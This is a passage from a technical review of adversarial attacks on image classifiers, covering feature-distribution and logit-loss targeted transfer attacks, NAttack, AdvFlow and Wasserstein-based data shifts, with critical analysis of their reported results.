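$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; p(y_{tgt} \mid h') + \eta\, D_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{\|h'-h\|_2}{\|h\|_2}$$

Here $h = f_l(x)$ stands for the original features and $h' = f_l(x+\delta)$ for the altered ones.

Inkawhich and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$. In practice the attack minimises a loss that uses $-\log p(y_{tgt} \mid h')$ in place of the target probability. It takes ten sign steps with momentum, as the Activation Attack does. With a budget of $\epsilon = 16/255$, each step moves a pixel by 1.6 colour levels.

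The disruption term greatly improved the attack despite its weight of one millionth, probably because the gradient of the main term fades. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the classifier's raw score is $-(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. Once $p$ is within roughly a millionth of 1, the disruption term can dominate the gradient. The update divides the gradient by its own size, so the step does not shrink as the gradient does. The disruption term would thus act mainly late in the attack, when it keeps the features moving even though $p$ is already close to 1.

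### Why a class probability can beat a target image

An example with two features shows the advantage over a single target image. Suppose the source class has features distributed as $\mathcal{N}((0,0), I)$ and the target class as $\mathcal{N}((4,0), I)$, and both are equally common. The attacker starts at $(0,0)$ and can move the features by at most 2.5. The best possible classifier for these two classes gives

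$$p(\text{target} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4f_1-8)}}$$

The second feature doesn't appear in the formula because the classes don't differ in it.

Suppose the Activation Attack aims at a target image with features $(4,3)$, which is 5 away from the source. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker gets halfway, to $(2, 1.5)$, where the probability of the target class is 0.5. An attacker who follows the class probability instead moves along the first axis to $(2.5, 0)$, where the probability is 0.88. Aiming at the target image uses part of the budget to change the second feature, which has nothing to do with the class. The Activation Attack makes this more likely by choosing the target image whose features are furthest from the source's.

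Aiming at the centre of the class would also have led to $(2.5, 0)$, but this works poorly when some features vary much more than others. Suppose the class means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, and the second feature has a standard deviation of 4 in both classes while the first still has 1. Moving 2.5 from $(0,0)$ towards the target's centre leads to about $(1.77, 1.77)$ and a probability of 0.27. The class probability rises fastest almost exactly along the first feature, which separates the classes far better. Moving the same distance in that direction leads to about $(2.5, 0.16)$ and a probability of 0.82.

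The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the target class in the original example made up only one image in 1,000, the probability at $(2.5, 0)$ would be below 1%, but it would still rise fastest in the same direction.

### A high probability without typical features

The classifier can assign a higher target-class probability to features that are less typical of that class. By the same formula, the probability at $(10, 0)$ differs from 1 by about $10^{-14}$, yet only about one image in 66 million from the class would have features that far from its centre. The most typical point of the class, $(4, 0)$, gets a slightly lower probability of 0.9997.

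The classifier $g$ estimates which class is more likely given some features, not how often the target class produces those features, as a density model would. Raising the output of $g$ moves features to the target's side of the boundary, but it can also move them past the region where the target class's features occur. Far from its training data, a trained network is even less reliable than the formula, because training did not determine its output there. The classifier that Kos and colleagues trained on VAE codes had the same weakness.

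This may help the attacker, who wants to get a label from another network with a different boundary. Features that overshoot the boundary in the attacker's own network are more likely to be past the victim's as well. The success of the disruption term fits this explanation, since the term rewards distance from the starting point and doesn't favour typical features. However, overshooting could also make the attack easier to detect. Sabour and colleagues had shown that features matched to a real image look statistically normal for their neighbourhood, but Inkawhich and colleagues didn't test whether this is true of FDA.

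### Results with ten and with 1,000 classes

The table shows how often the victim network predicted the target class in the 1,000-class test. Inkawhich and colleagues picked a random target class for each image and counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
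|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum method | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA, minimise source | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA, feature disruption | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

For attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the best version reached the target class 14 times as often as the momentum method, but it still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The "minimise source" version caused more errors of any kind on ResNet-50 (91.9%, compared with 81.7% for feature disruption), but fewer of them were predictions of the target class.

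Choosing the layers after seeing the results weakened the evidence for the Activation Attack. The 1,000-class test of FDA is better in this respect, because Inkawhich and colleagues found the best layers using ten classes, and those layers worked about as well on the other 990. That test did not include the Activation Attack. In the ten-class tests, FDA had higher targeted success than the Activation Attack, but its plain version usually caused fewer errors.

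The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's own network. In the ten-class tests, the best attack averaged 34% targeted success from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and only 2.3% from VGG-19, although VGG-19 was not especially hard to fool as a target. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore did not use VGG-19 as a source in the 1,000-class test, so the table shows only the two networks from which FDA had worked well.

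As with the Activation Attack, the best layer depended on the source network, not the victim. In DenseNet-121 it was the end of the third of four blocks, in ResNet-50 it was the fifth of six units in the third of four groups, and in VGG-19 it was one of the last convolutional layers.

Unlike the Activation Attack, FDA also has untargeted versions. They lower the probability of the original class, with or without the disruption term. With a budget of 8/255, the best version caused errors on 79% of images, 27 percentage points more than the best baseline. But for attacks from DenseNet-121, the disruption term alone did slightly better than any version that used a trained classifier. An attacker who accepts any error may therefore not need the classifiers.

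### From features of the task to features of one model

Inkawhich and colleagues explained the best layer as the one where a network's features already represent the classes but aren't yet adapted to that network's own output. They tested this explanation in several ways, using the auxiliary classifiers for measurement.

They measured how much an attack raised the target class's probability at each layer of the attacker's network and the victim's. The momentum method, which works on the output, raised it most in the last layers of the attacker's network, but this effect didn't necessarily carry over to the same part of the victim's. FDA applied at the best layer raised the probability throughout both networks. Attacks on the earliest layers they tried caused many errors, but the features no longer resembled the target class by the deeper layers, so making features resemble a class early in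 a network doesn't guarantee that the network will output that class.

Inkawhich and colleagues also compared the auxiliary classifiers at each layer with the network's own output for 500 images. In all three networks, agreement was low in the early layers and began to rise sharply just after the best layer. This evidence is useful because it locates a transition without relying on attack success. But classifiers at early layers may disagree with the output simply because those features are harder to classify. They also didn't use the turning point to predict the best layer of a new network, which would have been a stronger test.

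A third measurement was how well the classes separate at each layer. They counted the small steps needed to raise the confidence that an image belongs to another class to 99.9%, and subtracted the steps needed to reach the same confidence in its own class. DenseNet-121 generally had the most separated classes and VGG-19 the least, and the networks ranked in the same order by their success as source networks. If classes overlap in feature space, moving towards one may also mean moving towards several others. With only three networks, however, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

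### Attacking several layers at once

Later in 2020, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, extended FDA to several layers and to the output. They had noticed that at the best layer for transfer, the auxiliary classifiers agree poorly with the network's own predictions. An image could therefore satisfy the classifier and still miss the target class on the attacker's own network. Their extended objective is

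$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{l} \lambda_l \big[\, p(y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, D_l \,\big] - \gamma\, H\big(f(x+\delta), y_{tgt}\big)$$

where $D_l$ is the disruption term for layer $l$, $H$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the output and the weights $\lambda_l$ add up to 1. To choose the layers, they added one at a time, keeping whichever helped most on held-out images, and stopped at five.

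Each figure in the table is the targeted success rate over 75,000 attacks, again with ten steps and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum method | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| FDA, one layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| FDA, five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
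| FDA, one layer and output | 40.3% | 24.9% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| FDA, five layers and output | 57.9% | 43.5% | 50.1% | 48.0% |

One-layer FDA did worse here than in the earlier paper, reaching 20.4% instead of 30.9% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, even though this version included feature disruption. The difference may come from the new auxiliary classifiers, which had a simpler design with far fewer weights. Some of the gain from the extra layers therefore only offsets this drop.

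Adding the output loss doubled the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which does not fit well with the earlier paper's claim that the last layers are too specific to one model. A weaker version of that claim could still hold, because the momentum method, which uses only the output, succeeded just 3.0% of the time. On this reading, the output loss makes sure that the image reaches the target class, while the hidden layers make the change general enough to transfer.

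Experiments with different training data support the weaker form. Inkawhich and colleagues built two 15-class datasets that shared ten labels but no images. For example, the class "bird" consisted of juncos, magpies and three other species in one dataset, and of robins, chickadees and three others in the other. The full attack, transferred from a ResNet-50 trained on one dataset to a DenseNet-121 trained on the other, reached the target class 63.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the momentum method. But when the attacker's network was trained on all 1,000 classes and the victim's on only 15, adding the output loss lowered five-layer FDA's success rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. Information from the output seems to transfer only between networks trained on similar classes.

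FDA was less effective in the opposite situation. An attacker using a 15-class network produced the target class on a 1,000-class DenseNet-121 only about 12% of the time, compared with about 1% for the momentum method. A network not trained to distinguish bird species gives the attacker little information about how to imitate a particular one.

The attack can also provide the starting point for an attack that queries the victim model. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 2,000 queries per image raised the full attack's success rate from 57.9% to 92.9%. Starting from the momentum method instead, the success rate reached only 14.9% with the same number of queries.

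### A simpler loss and more steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, questioned whether any of this extra training was necessary. Earlier tests had typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer. That is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted ones keep improving for much longer. They ran attacks for 300 steps and replaced the cross-entropy loss with

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

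where $z_t$ is the network's logit for the target class. This attack needs no auxiliary classifiers and no images besides the one it changes.

Zhao and colleagues chose the logit loss because of its gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit $z_t$ is $-(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. When the attacker's network gives the target a probability of 99%, this derivative is only $-0.01$, while the derivative of the logit loss is always $-1$. They argue that the shrinking cross-entropy gradient stops the attack from improving.

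That is probably not the whole explanation. Their attacks use momentum, which divides each gradient by its size, and then keep only the signs, so a small gradient still moves the pixels by a full step. The two losses also point in different directions. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p_t) = \sum_{j\ne t} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_t)$$

It raises the target's logit and also lowers the logits of other classes, especially those the attacker's network still considers likely. These classes may differ between networks. A May 2021 draft by Zhao and colleagues gives some support for this, reporting that another well-known loss, which raises the target's logit but also suppresses a rival, did about 20% worse on average with ResNet-50 as the attacker's network.

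The attack also resizes and pads the image at random at every step before computing the gradient, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. With the cross-entropy loss, these random changes alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little difference. FDA's main baseline in 2020, the momentum method without such changes, was therefore weak.

Attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 using the logit loss succeeded 29.3% of the time after 20 steps, 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy and the same image changes, the success rate rose from 26.9% to only 42.6% over the same steps. The 300 steps took about three seconds per image. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit loss test with the published code and got 71.8%, averaged over five runs.

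### Whether the logit attack is better than FDA

Because FDA's code was not public, Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks only on unbounded images. To make one, the attacker starts from random noise and alters it over 200 steps, with no limit on how much it changes, to try to make the victim model classify it as a chosen class. They generated the images using ResNet-50.

| Attack | Victim DenseNet-121 | Victim VGG-16 |
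|---|---|---|
| PGD, without random resizing | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA, four layers and output | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy, with random resizing | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Logit loss, with random resizing | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Inkawhich and colleagues had already reported the PGD and FDA results, and Zhao and colleagues added the other two. All the attacks ran for 200 steps, so extra steps can't explain the jump from PGD to cross-entropy with resizing. Most of it probably comes from the random changes to the image, which FDA didn't use, although its design allows them. The comparison therefore shows that an attack on the output can beat FDA as published, but it doesn't show that auxiliary classifiers add nothing.

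Unbounded images also have little practical use, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Their results with the usual budget of 16/255 can be compared only roughly with those for FDA, because the two groups used different images and possibly different versions of VGG-16. Also, only Inkawhich and colleagues restricted the test to images that both networks classified correctly.

| Route | FDA, five layers and output, 10 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
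|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 43.5% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 48.0% | 13.5% | 38.7% |

With 300 steps, the logit attack does better when ResNet-50 is the source model, and FDA does better when DenseNet-121 is. FDA also makes much more progress in its first few steps. The final version of *On Success and Simplicity* says that the logit loss gives "even better results" than the resource-intensive methods, whereas the May 2021 draft called its results "competitive". For the ordinary budget, the draft's wording fits the evidence better. Running FDA for 300 steps with random resizing would settle the question more directly.

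The number of steps isn't a fair measure of effort. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, recommends comparing transfer attacks by running time, because an attacker wants the most success within the time available. By that standard, ten steps is an arbitrary limit on a method that can run 300 in a few seconds. It also warns against comparing an attack with baselines that assume less knowledge. FDA learns from a large labelled dataset, which the logit attack doesn't need.

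The amount of extra training depends on how many target classes the attacker wants. The five-layer attack needs five classifiers for a single target class and 5,000 to cover all possible classes. Each classifier is small and quick to train, and the attacker can reuse it for any number of images.

The logit attack also transferred poorly from VGG networks. From VGG-16, it reached the target on ResNet-50 only 11.2% of the time after 300 steps. The weak results of 2020 are therefore due more to VGG networks than to FDA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 because these networks have connections that skip over layers, which VGG lacks. An alternative explanation is that VGG's classes overlap more in feature space, though both could be true.

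Zhao and colleagues also varied the target class. When the target was the class the network ranked least likely for the original image, the logit attack succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for cross-entropy. When the target was the second most likely class, cross-entropy did better, with 89.9% to the logit attack's 83.8%. They also tested images made against four networks together on Google's commercial image-recognition service. The service returned the chosen label for 18 of 100 images and failed to return the correct label for 51, so reaching a chosen class on an unknown system remained much harder than causing an error.

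### Targeted transfer since then

Later attacks have treated the long run of 300 steps as standard and looked for gains elsewhere. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) returns to hidden features, but without training anything for each class. It rewards similarity between the features of the whole altered image and those of a part of it. This improved targeted transfer in every combination tested, but the gain was small when the attack already used the logit loss. The paper's explanation is that the logit term outweighs the similarity term, because a logit can grow without limit and the similarity can't.

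Changing the attacker's network can improve transfer more than changing the loss. Targeted examples transfer much better when they are made on a network that was adversarially trained with a very small perturbation budget. They transfer even to vision transformers and to CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions rather than assign fixed labels.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* accepts the conclusion that earlier work had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer. In 2025, however, Guo and colleagues still claimed that latent perturbations generally transfer better, relying on the 2019 and 2020 papers by Inkawhich's group. Those papers showed an advantage over the output-based attacks of their time, which ran for few steps and didn't vary the image, but that general advantage disappears against the stronger output-based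 attack of 2021. Guo and colleagues also write that FDA changes features across multiple layers. This is true of its successor, but in the original attack the attacker chooses a single layer in advance.

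## Three meanings of attacking a distribution

FDA takes one image and produces one image. The only distribution involved is that of the target class's features, which a trained classifier represents. Other work from the same years uses "attacking a distribution" in different senses. The phrase has three meanings, which differ in what the attacker chooses and what the budget limits.

A *class target* is a class whose typical representation one image should take on. The attacker has an image $x$ and looks for one change $\delta$:

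$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; s_c\big(f_l(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $s_c$ scores how well the features fit class $c$. In FDA it is the auxiliary classifier's probability.

An *attack distribution* also belongs to one image, but here the attacker's result is itself a distribution. The attacker looks for a distribution $\pi$ over altered images, all within the region $S(x)$ that the budget allows, so that a random draw from it will probably fool the victim:

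$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\big[L(x')\big]$$

where $L$ is small when the victim errs.

A *data shift* changes the distribution $P_0$ from which all the images and their labels come. The attacker replaces it with a nearby distribution $P$ on which the victim's average loss $J$ is as high as possible:

$$\max_{P:\, W(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

The budget $\rho$ now limits the distance $W$ between two distributions rather than the change to any one image.

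### NAttack

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, wanted a single black-box attack that would work against many defences. Their attacker can query the victim and see the probability $p_c$ it gives each class, but not its weights. For an image with label $y$, the loss is

$$L(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \log p_y(x') - \max_{c \ne y} \log p_c(x')\Big)$$

which reaches zero as soon as another class overtakes the correct one. NAttack minimises the average of this loss over a Gaussian:

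$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(\text{proj}_S(g(z))\big)\Big]$$

The function $g$ turns $z$ into an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\text{proj}_S$ moves that image into the allowed region around $x$. The Gaussian is a distribution over $z$, and these two steps convert it into a distribution over altered images.

The attacker can estimate the gradient of $J$ from queries alone. With $z_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i$ for $b$ draws of standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$,

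$$\nabla_\mu J \approx \frac{1}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b} L_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th altered image. Suppose $\mu$ is a single number and the attacker draws the noise values $+1$ and $-1$, whose losses turn out to be 3 and 1. The average of loss times noise is 1. The estimated gradient is positive, so $\mu$ moves down, towards the draw with the lower loss. Li and colleagues also rescale the losses in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the steps more stable.

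In the main experiments, the attack could run for up to 600 steps of 300 queries each, or 180,000 queries per image. Li and colleagues report that fewer than 100 steps are often enough with a good starting point. They trained a network to predict one, which cut the time for an ImageNet image from 71 to 48 seconds. BPDA, which had access to the attacked model's weights, took about 4 seconds.

NAttack succeeded on every image against six of 13 defences from 2018 and 2019, and on more than 90% of images against another five. The other two both used adversarial training. NAttack succeeded on 47.9% of images against the standard version, about the same as BPDA's 46.9%, and on 75.3% against a version with random weights.

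The distribution's contribution is less clear. A 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues already sampled from a Gaussian to estimate gradients, but used them to update a single image. Li and colleagues added three changes to that attack, one after another, and tested each version on a defence that combines adversarial training with a special encoding of the pixels. The original attack succeeded 42.3% of the time. Projecting each sampled image into the allowed region before querying it, instead of projecting the result of each step, raised this to 54.7%. Adding the function $g$ raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the losses raised it to 90.9%, close to NAttack's 91.2%. The largest gain came from $g$, a change of variables that an attack on a single image could also use.

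NAttack's learned distribution is also very simple. Li and colleagues fixed $\sigma^2$ at 0.01 in the main experiments and learned only the mean, so the result is one vector surrounded by noise of a preset size. To attack an image, they drew samples until one fooled the victim model. The success rates therefore don't measure what share of the distribution is adversarial. NAttack produces an attack distribution, but with $\sigma$ close to zero it would become an ordinary search for one image.

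### AdvFlow

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, kept NAttack's objective and moved the Gaussian into the latent space of a normalising flow. A normalising flow is a generative model built from invertible layers. It turns a code $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and running the layers backwards recovers the code exactly. The code has as many numbers as the image, so a flow doesn't compress anything. Its advantage is that one can calculate the probability density of any image:

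$$p(x) = p(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant accounts for how much $G$ stretches or shrinks space around $z$. Training adjusts $G$ to give the training images a high density.

AdvFlow trains the flow on clean images only, without the victim, and can then use it against any classifier of similar images. To attack $x$, it starts near the code $G^{-1}(x)$ and learns the mean of a Gaussian over codes, using the same query-based gradient as NAttack:

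$$x' = \text{proj}_S\big(G(z)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$$

Independent noise in the code produces correlated changes in the pixels. Suppose a flow turns the code $(z_1, z_2)$ into the two pixels $(z_1,\; z_1 + 0.1 z_2)$. Noise in $z_1$ moves both pixels together, while the same amount of noise in $z_2$ moves only the second pixel, and by a tenth as much. With a flow trained on photographs, noise in the code would similarly tend to change pixels in patterns that photographs contain.

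Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a version of this for small perturbations and conclude that NAttack can't generate perturbations like AdvFlow's, because its pixel changes are independent. That conclusion is too strong because only the noise around NAttack's mean is independent, and the mean can take any pattern that lowers the loss. On ImageNet even the noise isn't independent, because NAttack samples a small image and enlarges it by interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels change together.

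Dolatabadi and colleagues compared the attacks with perturbations limited to 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The defended classifiers used three forms of adversarial training: Free and Fast, which take relatively little computation, and a third that adds the task of recognising rotations. The query counts are averages over the images on which all the compared attacks succeeded.

| Victim | Success, NAttack | Success, AdvFlow | Queries, NAttack | Queries, AdvFlow |
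|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10, Free | 39.0% | 41.2% | 875 | 422 |
| CIFAR-10, Fast | 36.9% | 40.2% | 973 | 437 |
| CIFAR-10, rotations | 38.0% | 40.7% | 942 | 425 |
| SVHN, undefended | 98.8% | 90.3% | 409 | 1,572 |
| SVHN, Free | 50.3% | 50.8% | 903 | 693 |
| SVHN, Fast | 35.4% | 41.5% | 1,243 | 526 |
| SVHN, rotations | 41.5% | 44.2% | 756 | 480 |

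AdvFlow needed about four times as many queries as NAttack against undefended classifiers, but fewer against every defended one. This is likely because fine noise easily fools an undefended network, and the flow makes such noise harder to produce. Adversarial training removes much of that weakness, so structured changes become the better option. The gains in success rate are small, between 0.5 and 6 percentage points. SimBA, a simpler attack that tries one direction at a time, used fewer queries than AdvFlow on all four SVHN classifiers but succeeded less often on the defended ones.

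The main claim for AdvFlow is that its images are hard to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested three detectors after training them on a tenth of the clean, noisy and attacked images. They measured how often each detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those typical of each class, scored 98.0% against NAttack and 66.9% against AdvFlow. It scored 99.5% against AdvFlow with an untrained flow, so training the flow on clean images makes the attack harder to detect.

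On SVHN the advantage was smaller. The Mahalanobis score was 64.7% for AdvFlow and 73.2% for NAttack, and with another detector, LID, AdvFlow was slightly easier to detect than NAttack (61.1% against 57.7%). A score of 67% is well above guessing, so AdvFlow's images don't follow the same distribution as clean images, though they resemble them more than NAttack's do. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that AdvFlow's images stay closer to clean ones in the flow's latent space, but this is weak evidence because AdvFlow searches near the clean image's code in that space.

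### Moving data under an average budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, studied data shifts in order to defend against them. They measured the distance between two distributions by the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z') \sim M}\big[c(Z, Z')\big]$$

Each $M$ specifies how much probability to move from where to where, and $c$ is the cost of a move. This is a Wasserstein distance, and the distributions within $\rho$ of $P_0$ form a Wasserstein ball. For images, Sinha and colleagues set the cost to the squared Euclidean distance, or to infinity if the label changes.

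Suppose the data are four points on a line, at −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −4, and the classifier is wrong about any point that reaches 0. The squared distances to 0 are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 16. If no point's squared distance may exceed 1, as with an ordinary perturbation budget, the attacker can move the first two points to 0, and the error rate is 50%. If only the average must be at most 1, the squared distances can total 4. Moving the first three points uses 3.5 of this and raises the error rate to 75%. An attack on a distribution can also move part of a point's probability mass, so the attacker can use the remaining 0.5 to move 1/32 of the last point, which raises the error rate to 75.8%.

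A limit on the average change lets the attacker move easy points less and hard ones more, but it doesn't protect any single image from a large change. With 10,000 images and an average squared distance of 1, the attacker could move one image by a distance of 100 and leave the rest unchanged. The average MNIST digit, as a vector of pixel values, has a length of only 9.2, so this is more than enough to replace a 4 with a 9. Data shifts may therefore change an image's true class, as latent search may.

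The calculation is easier than the definition suggests. Sinha and colleagues use the identity

$$\sup_{P:\, W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, Z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and $\gamma$ acts as a price for each unit of cost. In the example, let an error count as a loss of 1 and set the price at 1/16. The first three points gain 1 by crossing and pay 0.016, 0.063 and 0.141, while the fourth would only break even. Their average net gain is 0.695, and adding $\gamma\rho = 0.0625$ gives 0.758, the error rate found above. Once the price is fixed, the attacker can treat each point separately. An attack on the whole distribution then consists of attacks on single points that share one price.

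Sinha and colleagues use the same penalty to train classifiers. Any penalty weight gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that one can solve the inner maximisation. If the network is smooth and the weight is high enough, which corresponds to a small budget, the maximisation has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. The guarantee doesn't extend to large budgets or to networks with the common ReLU activation, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

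### The Distributionally Adversarial Attack

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, used a data shift for attack. They objected that PGD alters each image without regard to the others, and proposed to look for the distribution $\mu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[J] + c\, D_{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p)$$

within a Wasserstein ball around the original distribution $p$. The second term rewards moving away from ordinary data, since earlier work, including PixelDefend, had found that adversarial examples lie where data are rare. AdvFlow has the opposite aim and tries to stay close to the data.

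In practice the distribution is a batch of $M$ images, usually 100 to 200. One version of the attack updates image $i$ by

$$x_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big\{x_i + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla J(x_i) + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla J(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $K$ is large when two images are similar. The image follows its own gradient and those of similar images, while the last term pushes it away from them. That push doesn't seem to follow from the objective. The divergence from $p$ grows when $\mu$ becomes more concentrated, so maximising it should pull similar images together.

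The clipping matters more because it keeps every image within a fixed distance of its own original. The attacker can't move one image less in order to move another further, as in the example with four points. Under this limit, the attacker gets the highest average loss by maximizing the loss on each image separately. Information from other images may still help the search escape a poor solution, but the limit no longer applies to the average distance, as it does in a Wasserstein ball. With $c = 0$ or a batch of one image, the attack becomes PGD.

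The results fit this reading. The table gives the accuracy left to adversarially trained networks.

| Victim | Runs per image | PGD | Distributionally Adversarial Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |

The MNIST result was enough for first place on a public leaderboard in 2018. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 11 images in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues attribute this small difference to data too complex for a small batch to represent. They report that their attack reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% under the fast gradient sign method with a random start. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of attacking a distribution, because their attack took 50 steps and the other took one.

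### Hard cases from 2016 and 2017

The encoder attack of Tabacof and colleagues minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, but it satisfies none of the three definitions. Its target distribution describes how precisely the encoder places one image, not how the images of a class vary, so the attack is feature matching with a different measure of distance. Suppose that in some coordinate the encoder gives the target image a standard deviation of 0.1, while the codes of its class have a standard deviation of 1. If the attacked image has the same narrow Gaussian but a mean 0.5 away, the divergence is $0.5^2/(2 \cdot 0.1^2) = 12.5$, a heavy penalty even though the code is well within the class.

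Kos and colleagues come closer with the mean code $\bar{z}$ of a class. For the codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of its images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|z - z_i\|^2 = \|z - \bar{z}\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|z_i - \bar{z}\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $z$, so aiming at the mean is the same as minimising the average squared distance to every code in the class. This makes the mean a class target, though a crude one. If a class has codes at −3 and 3, the mean is 0, but no image in the class has that code. The target would also be 0 if the codes were at −0.1 and 0.1.

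Their classifier attack, which steers the image with a classifier trained on VAE codes, is a better match for FDA. It came three years earlier and optimizes the same objective, except that it uses one classifier for all classes and a VAE's encoder in place of a classifier's layers. It was meant to produce a convincing reconstruction rather than a label.

LatentPoison's constant vector is the most awkward case. Adding $\Delta z$ to every code of a class translates the whole distribution of those codes. Creswell and colleagues mention this shift when they discuss detection, and their conclusion describes an attacker who alters the "latent distribution minimally (under a norm)". With squared distance as the transport cost, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new codes is $\|\Delta z\|^2$. The translation achieves this value, and no other transport plan can achieve a lower one, because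 the average squared length of the moves is at least the squared length of the average move. LatentPoison's loss also penalises the size of $\Delta z$, much as Sinha and colleagues penalise movement.

LatentPoison is therefore a very limited data shift in latent space, because every code in a class must move by the same amount. In the example with four points, moving each by 1 uses the whole budget and produces an error rate of 50% instead of 75.8%. The two classes also move in opposite directions. If smiling and unsmiling faces were equally common and their codes differed only by $\Delta z$, the attack would swap the two groups and leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged. It would then count as a shift only if one kept track of which faces were originally smiling.

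### What remains of the move to distributions

Guo and colleagues describe a turn to feature distributions between 2019 and 2021. The dates depend on the meaning.

| Meaning | Early cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Class target | Kos and colleagues, 2017 (class mean, classifier attack) | FDA, 2020 |
| Attack distribution | Li and colleagues, 2019 | Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2020 |
| Data shift | Sinha and colleagues, 2017; Creswell and colleagues, 2017 (translation only) | Zheng and colleagues, 2018 (in theory) |

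Of the three meanings, only the attack distribution first appears in the period that Guo and colleagues name. Class targets and data shifts were both in use by 2017. NAttack took the attack distribution from black-box optimisation rather than from attacks on representations. AdvFlow connects these two lines of work. It takes its objective from NAttack, and Dolatabadi and colleagues compare it to the 2018 latent search of Song and colleagues. Attacks on a single representation continued long after 2017. PhotoGuard, for example, uses a single target code.

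It is true, more narrowly, that in feature matching against classifiers, Inkawhich and colleagues moved from using a single target image in 2019 to using a trained model of the target class in 2020, citing the weaknesses of the single image.

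## Weakness and training in a classifier's hidden layers

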